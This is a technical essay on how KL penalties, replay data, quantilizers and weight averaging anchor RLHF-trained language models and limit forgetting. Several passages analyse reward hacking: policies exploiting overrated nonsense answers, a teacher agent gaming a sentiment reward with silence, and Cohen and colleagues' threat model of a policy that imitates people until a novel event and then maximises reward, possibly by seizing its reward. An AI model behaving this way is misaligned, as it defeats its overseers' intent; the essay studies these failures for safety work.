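Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is the usual one, B is less common but better, and C is nonsense that nobody writes but the reward model overrates. Both γ and β are 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in the data | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability under the reference model | about 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Optimum with the data term | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
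| Optimum with the KL penalty | 0.549 | 0.451 | 0.00003 |
| Optimum with both | 0.738 | 0.262 | 0.00001 |

With the data term, λ cannot be below 2, because C scores 2. At λ = 2, A has probability 0.5 · 0.9 / 2 = 0.225 and B has probability 0.5 · 0.1 / 1 = 0.05. The remaining 0.725 goes to C, a nonsense response that never appears in the data.

Under the KL penalty, the unnormalised weights are 0.9 for A, 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.739 for B and 0.000001 · e⁴ ≈ 0.00005 for C. Dividing by their sum gives C a probability of about 0.00003. Its reward would have to rise from 2 to about 7.2 for the policy to produce it half the time.

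The data term does much better if C is unavailable, for instance because a reliable checker rejects it. Then λ solves 0.45/λ + 0.05/(λ − 1) = 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.085. A gets a probability of about 0.415 and B about 0.585, so the policy moves towards the better answer but still often gives the old one.

The data term also preserves far more of A's probability when the reward is large. If C is left out and B's reward rises from 1 to 10, A keeps 4.5% of the probability under the data term but only about 0.000002% under the KL penalty. The KL penalty's exponential tilt can wipe out an old behaviour that scores poorly, while the data term reduces it only in proportion to the gap in reward.

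In this example, C's success comes from the direction of the divergence, not from using human text in place of a saved model. A forward KL penalty towards the reference model in the table, with the same weight of 0.5, also gives C about 0.725. C's one-in-a-million probability hardly matters, because forward KL averages over the reference model's samples and C is almost never among them.

Some programs use forward KL but are not labeled that way. GRPO usually estimates its KL term for each sampled token as log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1. The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating it with the sampled token held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL. Each sampled token is weighted by 1 − ρ/π, whereas the correct reverse-KL gradient would weight it by log(π/ρ). For answer C at a probability of 0.725, the weight is about 1 instead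 of 13.5. GRPO with this penalty may therefore protect less against rare exploits than one would expect from the name "KL penalty".

### What a small divergence guarantees

Training rarely reaches an exact optimum, so it's useful to know what a measured divergence implies by itself. Let E be any set of responses, such as all those that use a particular trick. Sorting responses into "in E" and "not in E" discards information, and this can't increase a KL divergence. So

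KL(π || ρ) ≥ π(E) · log( π(E)/ρ(E) ) + (1 − π(E)) · log( (1 − π(E)) / (1 − ρ(E)) )

Expand the logarithms. The parts that involve only π(E) add up to minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and that entropy is never more than log 2. The part with log(1 − ρ(E)) is positive or zero, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. Rearranging what remains gives a cap:

π(E) ≤ ( KL(π || ρ) + log 2 ) / log( 1/ρ(E) )

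The same steps with the data distribution p in front give a floor:

π(E) ≥ exp( −( KL(p || π) + log 2 ) / p(E) )

Suppose an event has probability one in a million under the reference model. If the reverse KL is 0.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), the cap on the event's probability under the policy is 5.7%. The log 2 term makes the cap loose when the KL is this small, and solving the original inequality numerically gives 1.2%. At 10 nats the cap is 77%, and at about 13.8 nats the policy can produce the event every time. Because the cap depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity, making an event a thousand times rarer under the reference model lowers the cap by far less than a thousandfold.

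The floor is useful only for common behaviour. With a forward KL of 0.1 nats, an event that makes up half the data keeps a probability of at least 20%. For an event that makes up 1% of the data, the floor is e⁻⁷⁹, which is effectively no guarantee, and even the exact minimum probability is about one in six million.

The same weakness affects the losses that developers monitor. Suppose the average next-token loss on a replay mixture rises by only 0.01 nats per token. If one language makes up 0.1% of the tokens and accounts for the entire rise, the loss on that language has risen by 10 nats per token. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A developer who cares about a rare ability should give it a larger share of the replay text or measure it separately.

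### The quantilizer's stronger cap

A cap on average divergence allows a policy to use all of the permitted divergence to make one bad response more likely. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the probability of each response separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions from a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

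A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. Multiplying this inequality by any non-negative cost and summing over the actions gives an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the cost function is unknown. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that meet this limit.

In the three-answer example, a 0.1-quantilizer built on the reference model gives C one time in 100,000 and B almost always. Capping every probability ratio at 10 also keeps the reverse KL to at most log 10, about 2.3 nats, but limiting the KL to 2.3 nats does not cap the ratios at 10. A policy with that KL could give C about 20% of the time.

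Under a KL penalty, the exact optimum can raise an output's probability relative to the reference model by at most a factor of exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. In the example, this cap is about 55, and C's probability rises 33-fold. At β = 0.02 and a reward range of one point, the cap is about 5 × 10²¹, which is almost no restriction.

A data term has no ratio cap, since C rises from zero to 0.725. At its optimum it has a ratio floor instead. Because λ is never more than r_max + γ,

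π(y) ≥ p(y) · γ / ( γ + r_max − r(y) )

A must keep at least a fifth of its data probability here, and it keeps a quarter. This lower bound is much better than the one from the average KL, because it guarantees rare and common responses the same fraction of their data probability. But it holds only at the optimum, and only when the reward and the data apply to the same context.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that it can be dangerous to give any probability to actions the demonstrators never take. Suppose the reward leaves out part of the designer's true aim, and the demonstrations satisfy that part reasonably well on average. If a strategy might take an action the demonstrators never take, the omitted part could be one that fits these assumptions and makes the strategy's expected performance arbitrarily bad. Carey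 applies this result to methods that choose an action by adding a reward term to an imitation term. Answer C is a small example of the result.

Carey shows that quantilizers lose their advantage if the reward can underestimate some actions by an unbounded amount. In Carey's three simulated control tasks, quantilizers did better than agents trained only on the flawed reward, but clearly beat plain imitation in just one. In text generation, a 0.1-quantilizer that picks each token separately can make a 100-token response up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The limit on this ratio therefore has to apply to complete responses or, for a long-running agent, to complete courses of action.

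### When the anchors use different contexts

The example gave the reward and the data the same context. In PPO-ptx the reward comes from customers' prompts and the data term from web pages and books, which overlap very little. Suppose they never overlap. Write x for a reward prompt and c for a context in the data. The full objective is then

Σ over x of [ expected reward at x − β · KL at x ] + γ · Σ over c of [ expected log π at c ]

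If training can choose the policy's probabilities independently in each context, the two sums share no variables and can be maximized separately. The optimal policy on reward prompts is then the reference model's distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), regardless of γ, while on data contexts it matches the data distribution, regardless of the reward and β.

The KL penalty constrains the model only on customers' prompts, and the pretraining term constrains it only on pretraining text. Without the KL penalty, the best policy on customers' prompts is whichever one maximises the reward, even through exploits, no matter how much pretraining data the developer adds. If French never comes up in customers' prompts, an objective without the pretraining term has the same value whether the model keeps its French or replaces it with noise.

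If a policy had separate weights for each context, gradient training wouldn't make it forget anything, because an update on an English prompt wouldn't change its behavior on French text. Forgetting happens because contexts share weights. Any protection that one anchor gives to contexts covered by the other also depends on those shared weights.

This protection depends on the prompts used to compute the KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights, *EMA Policy Gradient* approximates the KL divergence as ½ · ΔᵀFΔ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the policy's outputs. A KL penalty on reward prompts uses the F of those prompts, which differs from the F of French text.

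Suppose a certain direction changes French a hundred times as much as it changes answers to customers, measured by the F of each. Holding the KL on customers' prompts to 0.02 nats still permits a KL of 2 nats on French. A stronger KL penalty would reduce both, but it would also limit the changes that raise reward. An anchor on French text penalises the damage directly, so training can move in another direction that gives similar reward with less damage to French. This could explain why InstructGPT's pretraining term succeeded where a larger β failed, though nobody measured these quantities for InstructGPT.

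The optimiser may make the KL penalty less effective. Adam rescales each weight's step, so weights that hardly affect the new prompts can move as far as those that affect them most, while barely changing the penalty.

When a policy can represent only certain distributions, its shape can also change which direction of KL forgets less. *Retaining by Doing* models old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves and trains a policy to cover the new one. When the policy was a single bell curve, reaching 90% overlap with the new task lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two curves, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL left the old curve nearly intact. The KL here is the training objective for the new task, not an anchor, but the simulation still shows that it isn't safe to assume forward KL forgets less because it covers everything.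 Experiments are needed to measure how much one anchor protects the other's contexts.

### Replay text from the model and from people

A data anchor that uses text written by the reference model is a form of checkpoint anchor. Substituting ρ for the text's distribution in the earlier forward-KL formula shows that the next-token loss on this text equals KL(ρ || π) plus a constant. Marek and colleagues use this identity for their self-generated replay. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches it from reinforcement learning, where a forward-KL objective with the reward set to zero becomes maximum-likelihood training on the old policy's samples. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) likewise describes a forward KL to the initial policy as creating an "anchor dataset" for rehearsing the model's earlier knowledge.

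Human text differs by the reference model's own errors. Let D be the distribution of human texts d. The amount by which the policy's loss on that text exceeds the reference model's is

E_D[ log ρ(d) − log π(d) ] = KL(D || π) − KL(D || ρ)

The last term is the reference model's modelling error. Because of it, the excess can be negative, which happens when the policy predicts human text better than the reference model does. On self-generated text, the corresponding excess is KL(ρ || π), which is never negative.

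Suppose people continue a phrase one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, while the saved model assigns these continuations probabilities of 80% and 20%. Human replay text pulls the policy towards 60/40, while self-generated text holds it at 80/20. At the start of fine-tuning, the policy equals the saved model, so self-generated text exerts no pull on average, but human text does. The pull from human text may improve the model, or it may teach it an unfamiliar and unwanted distribution.

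Replay distillation on the human text would also hold the policy at 80/20. With distillation, who wrote the replay text affects only where the policy is held in place.

The equality for self-generated text holds only if the text is sampled from the model's unaltered distribution. Developers often make text tidier by sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, or by excluding unlikely tokens. Such samples come from a narrower distribution than ρ, and training on them pulls the policy towards it. Even with unaltered sampling, the two losses agree only on average, and their measured results differ.

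### Anchoring to an imitation of people

All this assumes the reference model is worth staying close to. It was trained to imitate people, and a developer who adds a KL penalty for safety usually hopes to keep the policy close to what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty may fail at this even if the imitation is very good.

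KL divergences do not satisfy the triangle inequality, as distances do. Let τ be a trusted human policy that never takes some terrible action, and let the imitator ρ take it with a tiny probability. KL(τ || ρ), which imitation training makes small, is small here. A policy π that copies ρ exactly has KL(π || ρ) = 0, but KL(π || τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes the action that τ never takes.

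In unfamiliar situations, even a careful imitator can't keep the probability of reward-maximising behaviour tiny. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour, with longer programs starting at lower weights. For each program that behaves like a person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E and then maximises reward. If E has never happened, both programs fit the training data equally well. If the extra instructions take k bits, the imitator has to give the longer program at least 2⁻ᵏ of the shorter one's weight.

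A policy that switches to maximising reward after E therefore incurs a total KL of roughly k bits over its whole lifetime, which is small if both the event and the goal are simple to describe. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They assume that reward close to the maximum is a bad outcome, for example because an agent can get it by seizing control of its own reward.

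One experiment tested part of this on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral generated the student's replies and served as the reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and with 10 nats it did the same less reliably. The student responded to silence with empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. The 20-nat agent used most of its budget early to establish this pattern. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a pattern with a one in 22,000 probability into a certainty, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of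 the time.

The experiment shows that a policy can push a language model into a simple, unhumanlike pattern while incurring little KL penalty. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour will itself be simple, which is the more worrying step in the theory. The researchers left out one of the four runs with the smaller budget because its agent had learned too little.

Training on the trusted people's own text removes the imitator from the argument, but a data anchor still allows the same failure as ordinary imitation training because both keep KL(τ || π) small. In the example with the terrible action, a policy that takes it with a tiny probability has a very small KL(τ || π) and an infinite KL(π || τ).

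The trusted data contain no context in which the unprecedented event E has happened, so a policy that imitates people until E and then maximises reward gets a perfect score on the data term. The same switch incurs a KL penalty of up to k bits. On this argument, replacing the reference model with the trusted data weakens the constraint. Shared weights might still carry human-like behaviour over into new situations, but the objective doesn't require it.

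A designer would like to limit KL(π || τ), averaged over the policy's own actions. Computing it requires the probability that the trusted people would have taken each of those actions. A collection of their text provides samples but no probabilities for actions outside it, so developers need a reference model.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If the true model τ is in the set, this probability is never above the true one, so KL(π || pessimistic imitator) is at least KL(π || τ), and limiting the first also limits the second. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language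 model.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even with a perfect reference model, a KL cap limits how often the policy does things the reference model rarely does, but not how much reward they bring. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. A heavy tail means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

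The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of responses with reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. If T(t) is the original probability of these responses, the KL divergence from the reference model is about (c/t) · log( c / (t · T(t)) ). Suppose T(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t is a million. The policy then produces such a response once in 100,000 times and gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, T(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence approaches c, or 10 nats, as t grows, and no choice of t brings it close to zero.

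If the huge rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy is no more useful than the reference model, because the two otherwise behave almost identically. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also fails, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. They also searched automatically for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so there may be others that the model overrates more.

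One paper proves that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Real reward models still suffer from over-optimisation, which the paper attributes to errors that depend on quality. It concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed failure, although it could misstate the goal where very large successes are real, as in trading. A data term can still fail when the reward is limited. Moving a small share ε of the probability onto an unseen response adds a penalty of about γε, however rare the response is under any reference model. An ordinary reward is enough to outweigh that penalty, as with answer C, which needed a reward of only 2.

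## Comparisons in preference and reward training of language models

The data anchor's advantage is less clear in later comparisons than in InstructGPT's. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that, on a small open model, averaging the weights from before and after training usually worked better than either pretraining data or a KL penalty. Other researchers used no data anchor and little or no KL penalty and still saw little forgetting, though mostly with large models or with rewards that a program could check.

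### Replay and KL penalties on a 3B model

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public, so they could replay the actual text. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and then trained it on human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They count only the performance lost in that last step as alignment tax. By this definition, most of InstructGPT's decline on zero-shot DROP would not count.

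The benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions on commonsense and school subjects (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and French-to-English translation.

Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is simpler than PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the ordinary next-token loss. As the reward rose over the rounds, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

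Lin and colleagues tried these remedies alongside weight averaging:

- stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds
- penalising the absolute or squared change in the weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them
- distillation, with a penalty on the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

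Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods.

A separate test of replay added between 0.25 and 4 tokens of pretraining text for each token of alignment data. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest replay sample had 1.6 billion. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense and translation.

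The tests of the KL penalty used PPO instead, with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger β reduced some of the forgetting, but averaging was much more effective at the same reward. β could not go below 0.05 because training in this set-up needed the penalty to avoid collapse. In more than 20 runs with a lighter penalty, PPO collapsed before it reached its best reward, and the model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences.

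These experiments tested replay and the KL penalty with different training algorithms and used only averaging with both, so they do not rank replay against the KL penalty. The replay runs were also not on-policy, because Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on a fixed set of winning responses saved from a completed run, plus the pretraining text. These runs tested a data anchor in supervised training on high-reward responses, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO-ptx.

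### How much pretraining text is enough

Lin and colleagues suggest that replay fell short because it covered so little of the corpus that some abilities were underrepresented. They give the share covered as about 0.01% in the main text and 0.03% in an appendix. The second figure matches a sample of 400 million tokens from the 1.2-trillion-token corpus, but their largest sample, 1.6 billion tokens, is 0.13% of it.

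The share of the corpus that is replayed is probably the wrong quantity to look at, though it is tiny even after the correction. A random sample contains each kind of text in roughly the same proportion as the corpus, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million. If French makes up 0.1% of the corpus, it makes up about 0.1% of the replay text, or 1.6 million tokens in the largest run. Replaying ten times as much of the corpus would include more French, but French would still make up only about 0.1% of the replay text in each update.

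An ability's rarity in the corpus could matter a great deal. This explanation fits the translation result, but it fits the commonsense result less well because most of the sample is ordinary English.

InstructGPT replayed more pretraining text than Lin and colleagues did, but not vastly more. Its two million documents contained at most about 4 billion tokens, which were enough for the 175B model to recover most of the translation performance it had lost. The two studies differed more in how heavily they weighted pretraining text relative to alignment text. Lin and colleagues did not multiply the replay loss by a separate weight, so pretraining text never counted for more than four times as much as alignment text. InstructGPT used eight documents per response, most of them probably much longer than the response, and also gave them a separate weight, but its normalisation is too unclear for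 an exact comparison. In supervised experiments, Marek and colleagues gave their replay term a weight of 10 to minimise forgetting.

So the data anchor in Lin and colleagues' runs may have been too weak. Raising its weight while keeping the same 1.6 billion tokens would test that explanation against theirs.

### Why averaging the weights works

Call the weights before RLHF θ₀ and the weights after it θ. The averaged model has weights

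θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

This keeps the model near a checkpoint, but it isn't an anchor in the strict sense because the training objective doesn't change. It takes little compute, since a developer can get a range of trade-offs from one training run by trying different values of α afterwards, without any old data.

A rough calculation shows why averaging can do well. The averaged model has moved a fraction α of the way from θ₀ to θ. For small changes in the weights, reward rises roughly in proportion to the size of the move, while KL divergence from the original model grows roughly with its square. At α = 0.5, the model therefore keeps about half the reward gain with about a quarter of the divergence. The same calculation applies to anything that shortens the move, including early stopping, so it cannot explain why averaging did better than the other remedies.

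Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which sometimes fails. Under their formula, if two models solve similar tasks with n features each and share none of them, the averaged model is as accurate as one with 2n features. Averaging doesn't help if the models rely on exactly the same features or if the tasks are unrelated.

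They expected the lower layers of a language model to handle functions that most tasks need, such as representing words, so averaging should help most there. To test this, they split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the lowest eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, which is hard to explain as a simple compromise between two models.

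Lin and colleagues then gave each part its own averaging ratio. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. For a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. These gains are modest. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training. A model that close to its starting point would probably not win more often than the fully trained one, so in these tests they may have used α for the share of the change removed rather than the share kept.

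### Large models without pretraining data

Some models appear to need neither pretraining data nor a KL penalty. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without mixing in pretraining text. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference corresponds to human preference odds of about 1.1 to 1. They thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

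The smaller models did much worse on benchmarks after training, a loss known as an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models did better than before on zero-shot benchmarks and about the same on few-shot ones. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only individual benchmark that did not improve. Bai and colleagues put the boundary between the smaller and larger models at roughly 10 billion parameters.

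They also ran the same training on models they had first fine-tuned on Python code. The human feedback contained hardly any programming, so this was a fair test of whether models would keep a skill that the training didn't exercise. Coding scores fell in small models and rose in large ones. The gain at 52B parameters was modest, and giving the original code model a good prompt worked slightly better.

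Several things besides size could have produced this pattern. Almost all the human feedback concerned responses written by 52B models, so it was poorly suited to the smaller models. The prompts for the multiple-choice tests listed the answer options, a format that tends to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'. Before reinforcement learning, the starting models had also been trained to reproduce the predictions of a 52B model that had a helpful-assistant prompt in front of the text. This training used 350 million tokens, with half of the text drawn from pretraining data, and is close to replay distillation with a prompted model as the target.

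Bai and colleagues' results also conflict with InstructGPT's on zero-shot HellaSwag. PPO without pretraining data left the 175B InstructGPT model almost 4 points below GPT-3, while Bai and colleagues' 52B model improved, so size can't explain the difference. However, InstructGPT's model had already lost nearly 3 of those points in supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, a stage that Bai and colleagues skipped. That may have protected their models as much as their size did. Their benchmarks also left out translation and the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most.

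Other evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on answers to chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on the new questions came with a substantial loss on older benchmarks. In robot control, however, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that a large pretrained model could learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning without much forgetting, while a network with 12 million parameters that started from similar performance could not. Forgetting returned in the large model when the researchers removed either LoRA or on-policy training.

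Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. The calculation for weight averaging uses this relation. Where it holds, halving the divergence reduces the reward gain by only about 29%.

### Likelihood terms on preferred responses

Some methods train directly on pairs of responses and put a likelihood term where a reference model would normally stand. Most of them build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

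r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Only differences in reward affect which response people are predicted to prefer, so the term with Z cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺)/ρ(y⁺) ) − β · log( π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the preferred response becomes 100 times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely, the loss improves, even though the model now gives both of them less often. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody has rated. A likelihood term, −λ · log π(y⁺), discourages this. In the example it adds 4.6λ to the loss, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

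*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a ranking loss without a reference model. The loss trains the policy to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. A separate next-token loss on a target response, such as one from the supervised fine-tuning data, keeps the policy near the supervised model, so training doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

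*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), a method for machine translation, replaces the reference model in DPO with a uniform distribution, so the reference terms in the loss cancel. To make up for the lost terms, the method limits the forward KL divergence from the distribution of preferred translations to the policy, in practice by adding the next-token loss on those translations.

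Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason for such a term in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who picks the reward function. The adversary has to fit the human comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise tries to make the policy look bad next to a baseline, such as the source of the preferred responses. For any reward r, the best policy under a KL penalty achieves a penalised reward of β · log Z. By the formula above, the baseline's average reward is β · E_base[ log(π/ρ) ] + β · log Z. Subtract the second from the first and log Z disappears:

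penalised reward − baseline reward = −β · E_base[ log π ] + constant

The right-hand side is the next-token loss on the baseline's responses, multiplied by β. Fitting the comparisons adds the DPO loss, so the cautious objective is the DPO loss plus this supervised loss. The combination did better than DPO alone in experiments. It keeps DPO's reference model, so here the supervised loss supplements the reference model rather than replacing it.

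All three methods apply the likelihood term to fine-tuning data, so Liu and colleagues' result is more relevant to reward over-optimisation than to the breadth of what a model retains. The likelihood term might even make forgetting worse, since training on text from another writer or model tends to cause more forgetting than training on the model's own samples.

### Training on the model's own samples

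Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty and no data anchor. For mathematics and chemistry, supervised training used correct answers written by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Because the trade-off depends on settings such as the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best results of each method.

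Scores on six older benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they dropped with supervised training, most sharply in mathematics. On random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks, the model's internal representations scored 0.94 for similarity to the original's after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, where 1 means no change.

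*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on one task, then tested on the others and on some tasks that no model had been trained on. A 70B Llama model generated the responses for supervised training. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models, and a negative loss means scores on the other tasks improved.

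| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
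| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference. The exception was Llama trained to follow instructions, which also had the largest loss under reinforcement learning. A checkpoint anchor may therefore still be useful where on-policy training causes forgetting.

Both groups tested whether some other feature of reinforcement learning explained why it preserved old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that trains only on the model's correct samples, without penalizing wrong ones, and it retained old abilities about as well. An off-policy method that used wrong answers behaved like supervised training. In *Retaining by Doing*, sampling once from the original model and training on its correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but collecting fresh samples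 at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it.

A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) helps to explain why the source of the answers matters. Suppose the original model ρ succeeds on a prompt with probability s and the trained model π with probability t. The forward KL divergence splits into three parts:

KL(ρ || π) = [ s · log(s/t) + (1 − s) · log( (1 − s)/(1 − t) ) ] + s · KL(ρ⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − s) · KL(ρ⁻ || π⁻)

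The plus signs mark each model's distribution over successful answers, and the minus signs mark its distribution over failures. The part in square brackets is the same for any model that improves by the same amount. It is 1.19 nats for an improvement from 25% success to 90%. The other two parts are zero if the model keeps its old mixes of right and wrong answers. Copying a teacher with a different style of right answer adds to the divergence without making the model more successful. *Denser ≠ Better* derives extra forgetting from such a mismatch, but it assumes without testing that forgetting follows KL.

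Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, so many solutions were equally good. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to the original caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also found that a model trained on the answers of a reinforcement-learned model matched its trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. These results suggest that on-policy training preserves old abilities only because it tends to stay close to the starting point.

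Two theoretical papers describe how supervised training can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can forget even when every demonstration is correct, if it also learns the demonstrator's style. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model that mixes an old kind of output with a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the share of the old kind to zero, even though the model could represent both. If replayed old data made up a fraction f of the training data in this set-up, the best-fitting model would give the old kind a share of exactly f.

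### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

The evidence that KL divergence on the new prompts determines how much a model forgets gets weaker as the experiments get more realistic. If the rule held, developers could monitor or penalise that divergence and would have little need for old data.

Shenfeld and colleagues' R² of 0.96 for forward KL came from the small digit network, where reverse KL gave 0.93 and measures of how far the weights had moved gave between 0.34 and 0.58. For their language models, the R² was 0.71. The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* corresponds to an R² of only about 0.27, and some of its results are far from any common curve. A 1B Llama model that learned arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning had a KL of 70.6 and lost no performance on other tasks. The same model, trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, had a KL of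 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Raw KL values may not be comparable between tasks whose answers differ in length.

Results from 2026 support the advantage of reinforcement learning more than they support the rule. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better at similar performance on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same result on science questions with a 3B Qwen model, though reinforcement learning learned the new task more slowly. It also reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the groups of components inside the network that carry out particular computations.

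The counterexamples mostly come from small studies. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new facts to a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. Larger KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation was computed from only six training runs, so even its sign is uncertain. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of how far a model's outputs had moved. Two of its models had moved by almost exactly the same amount, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

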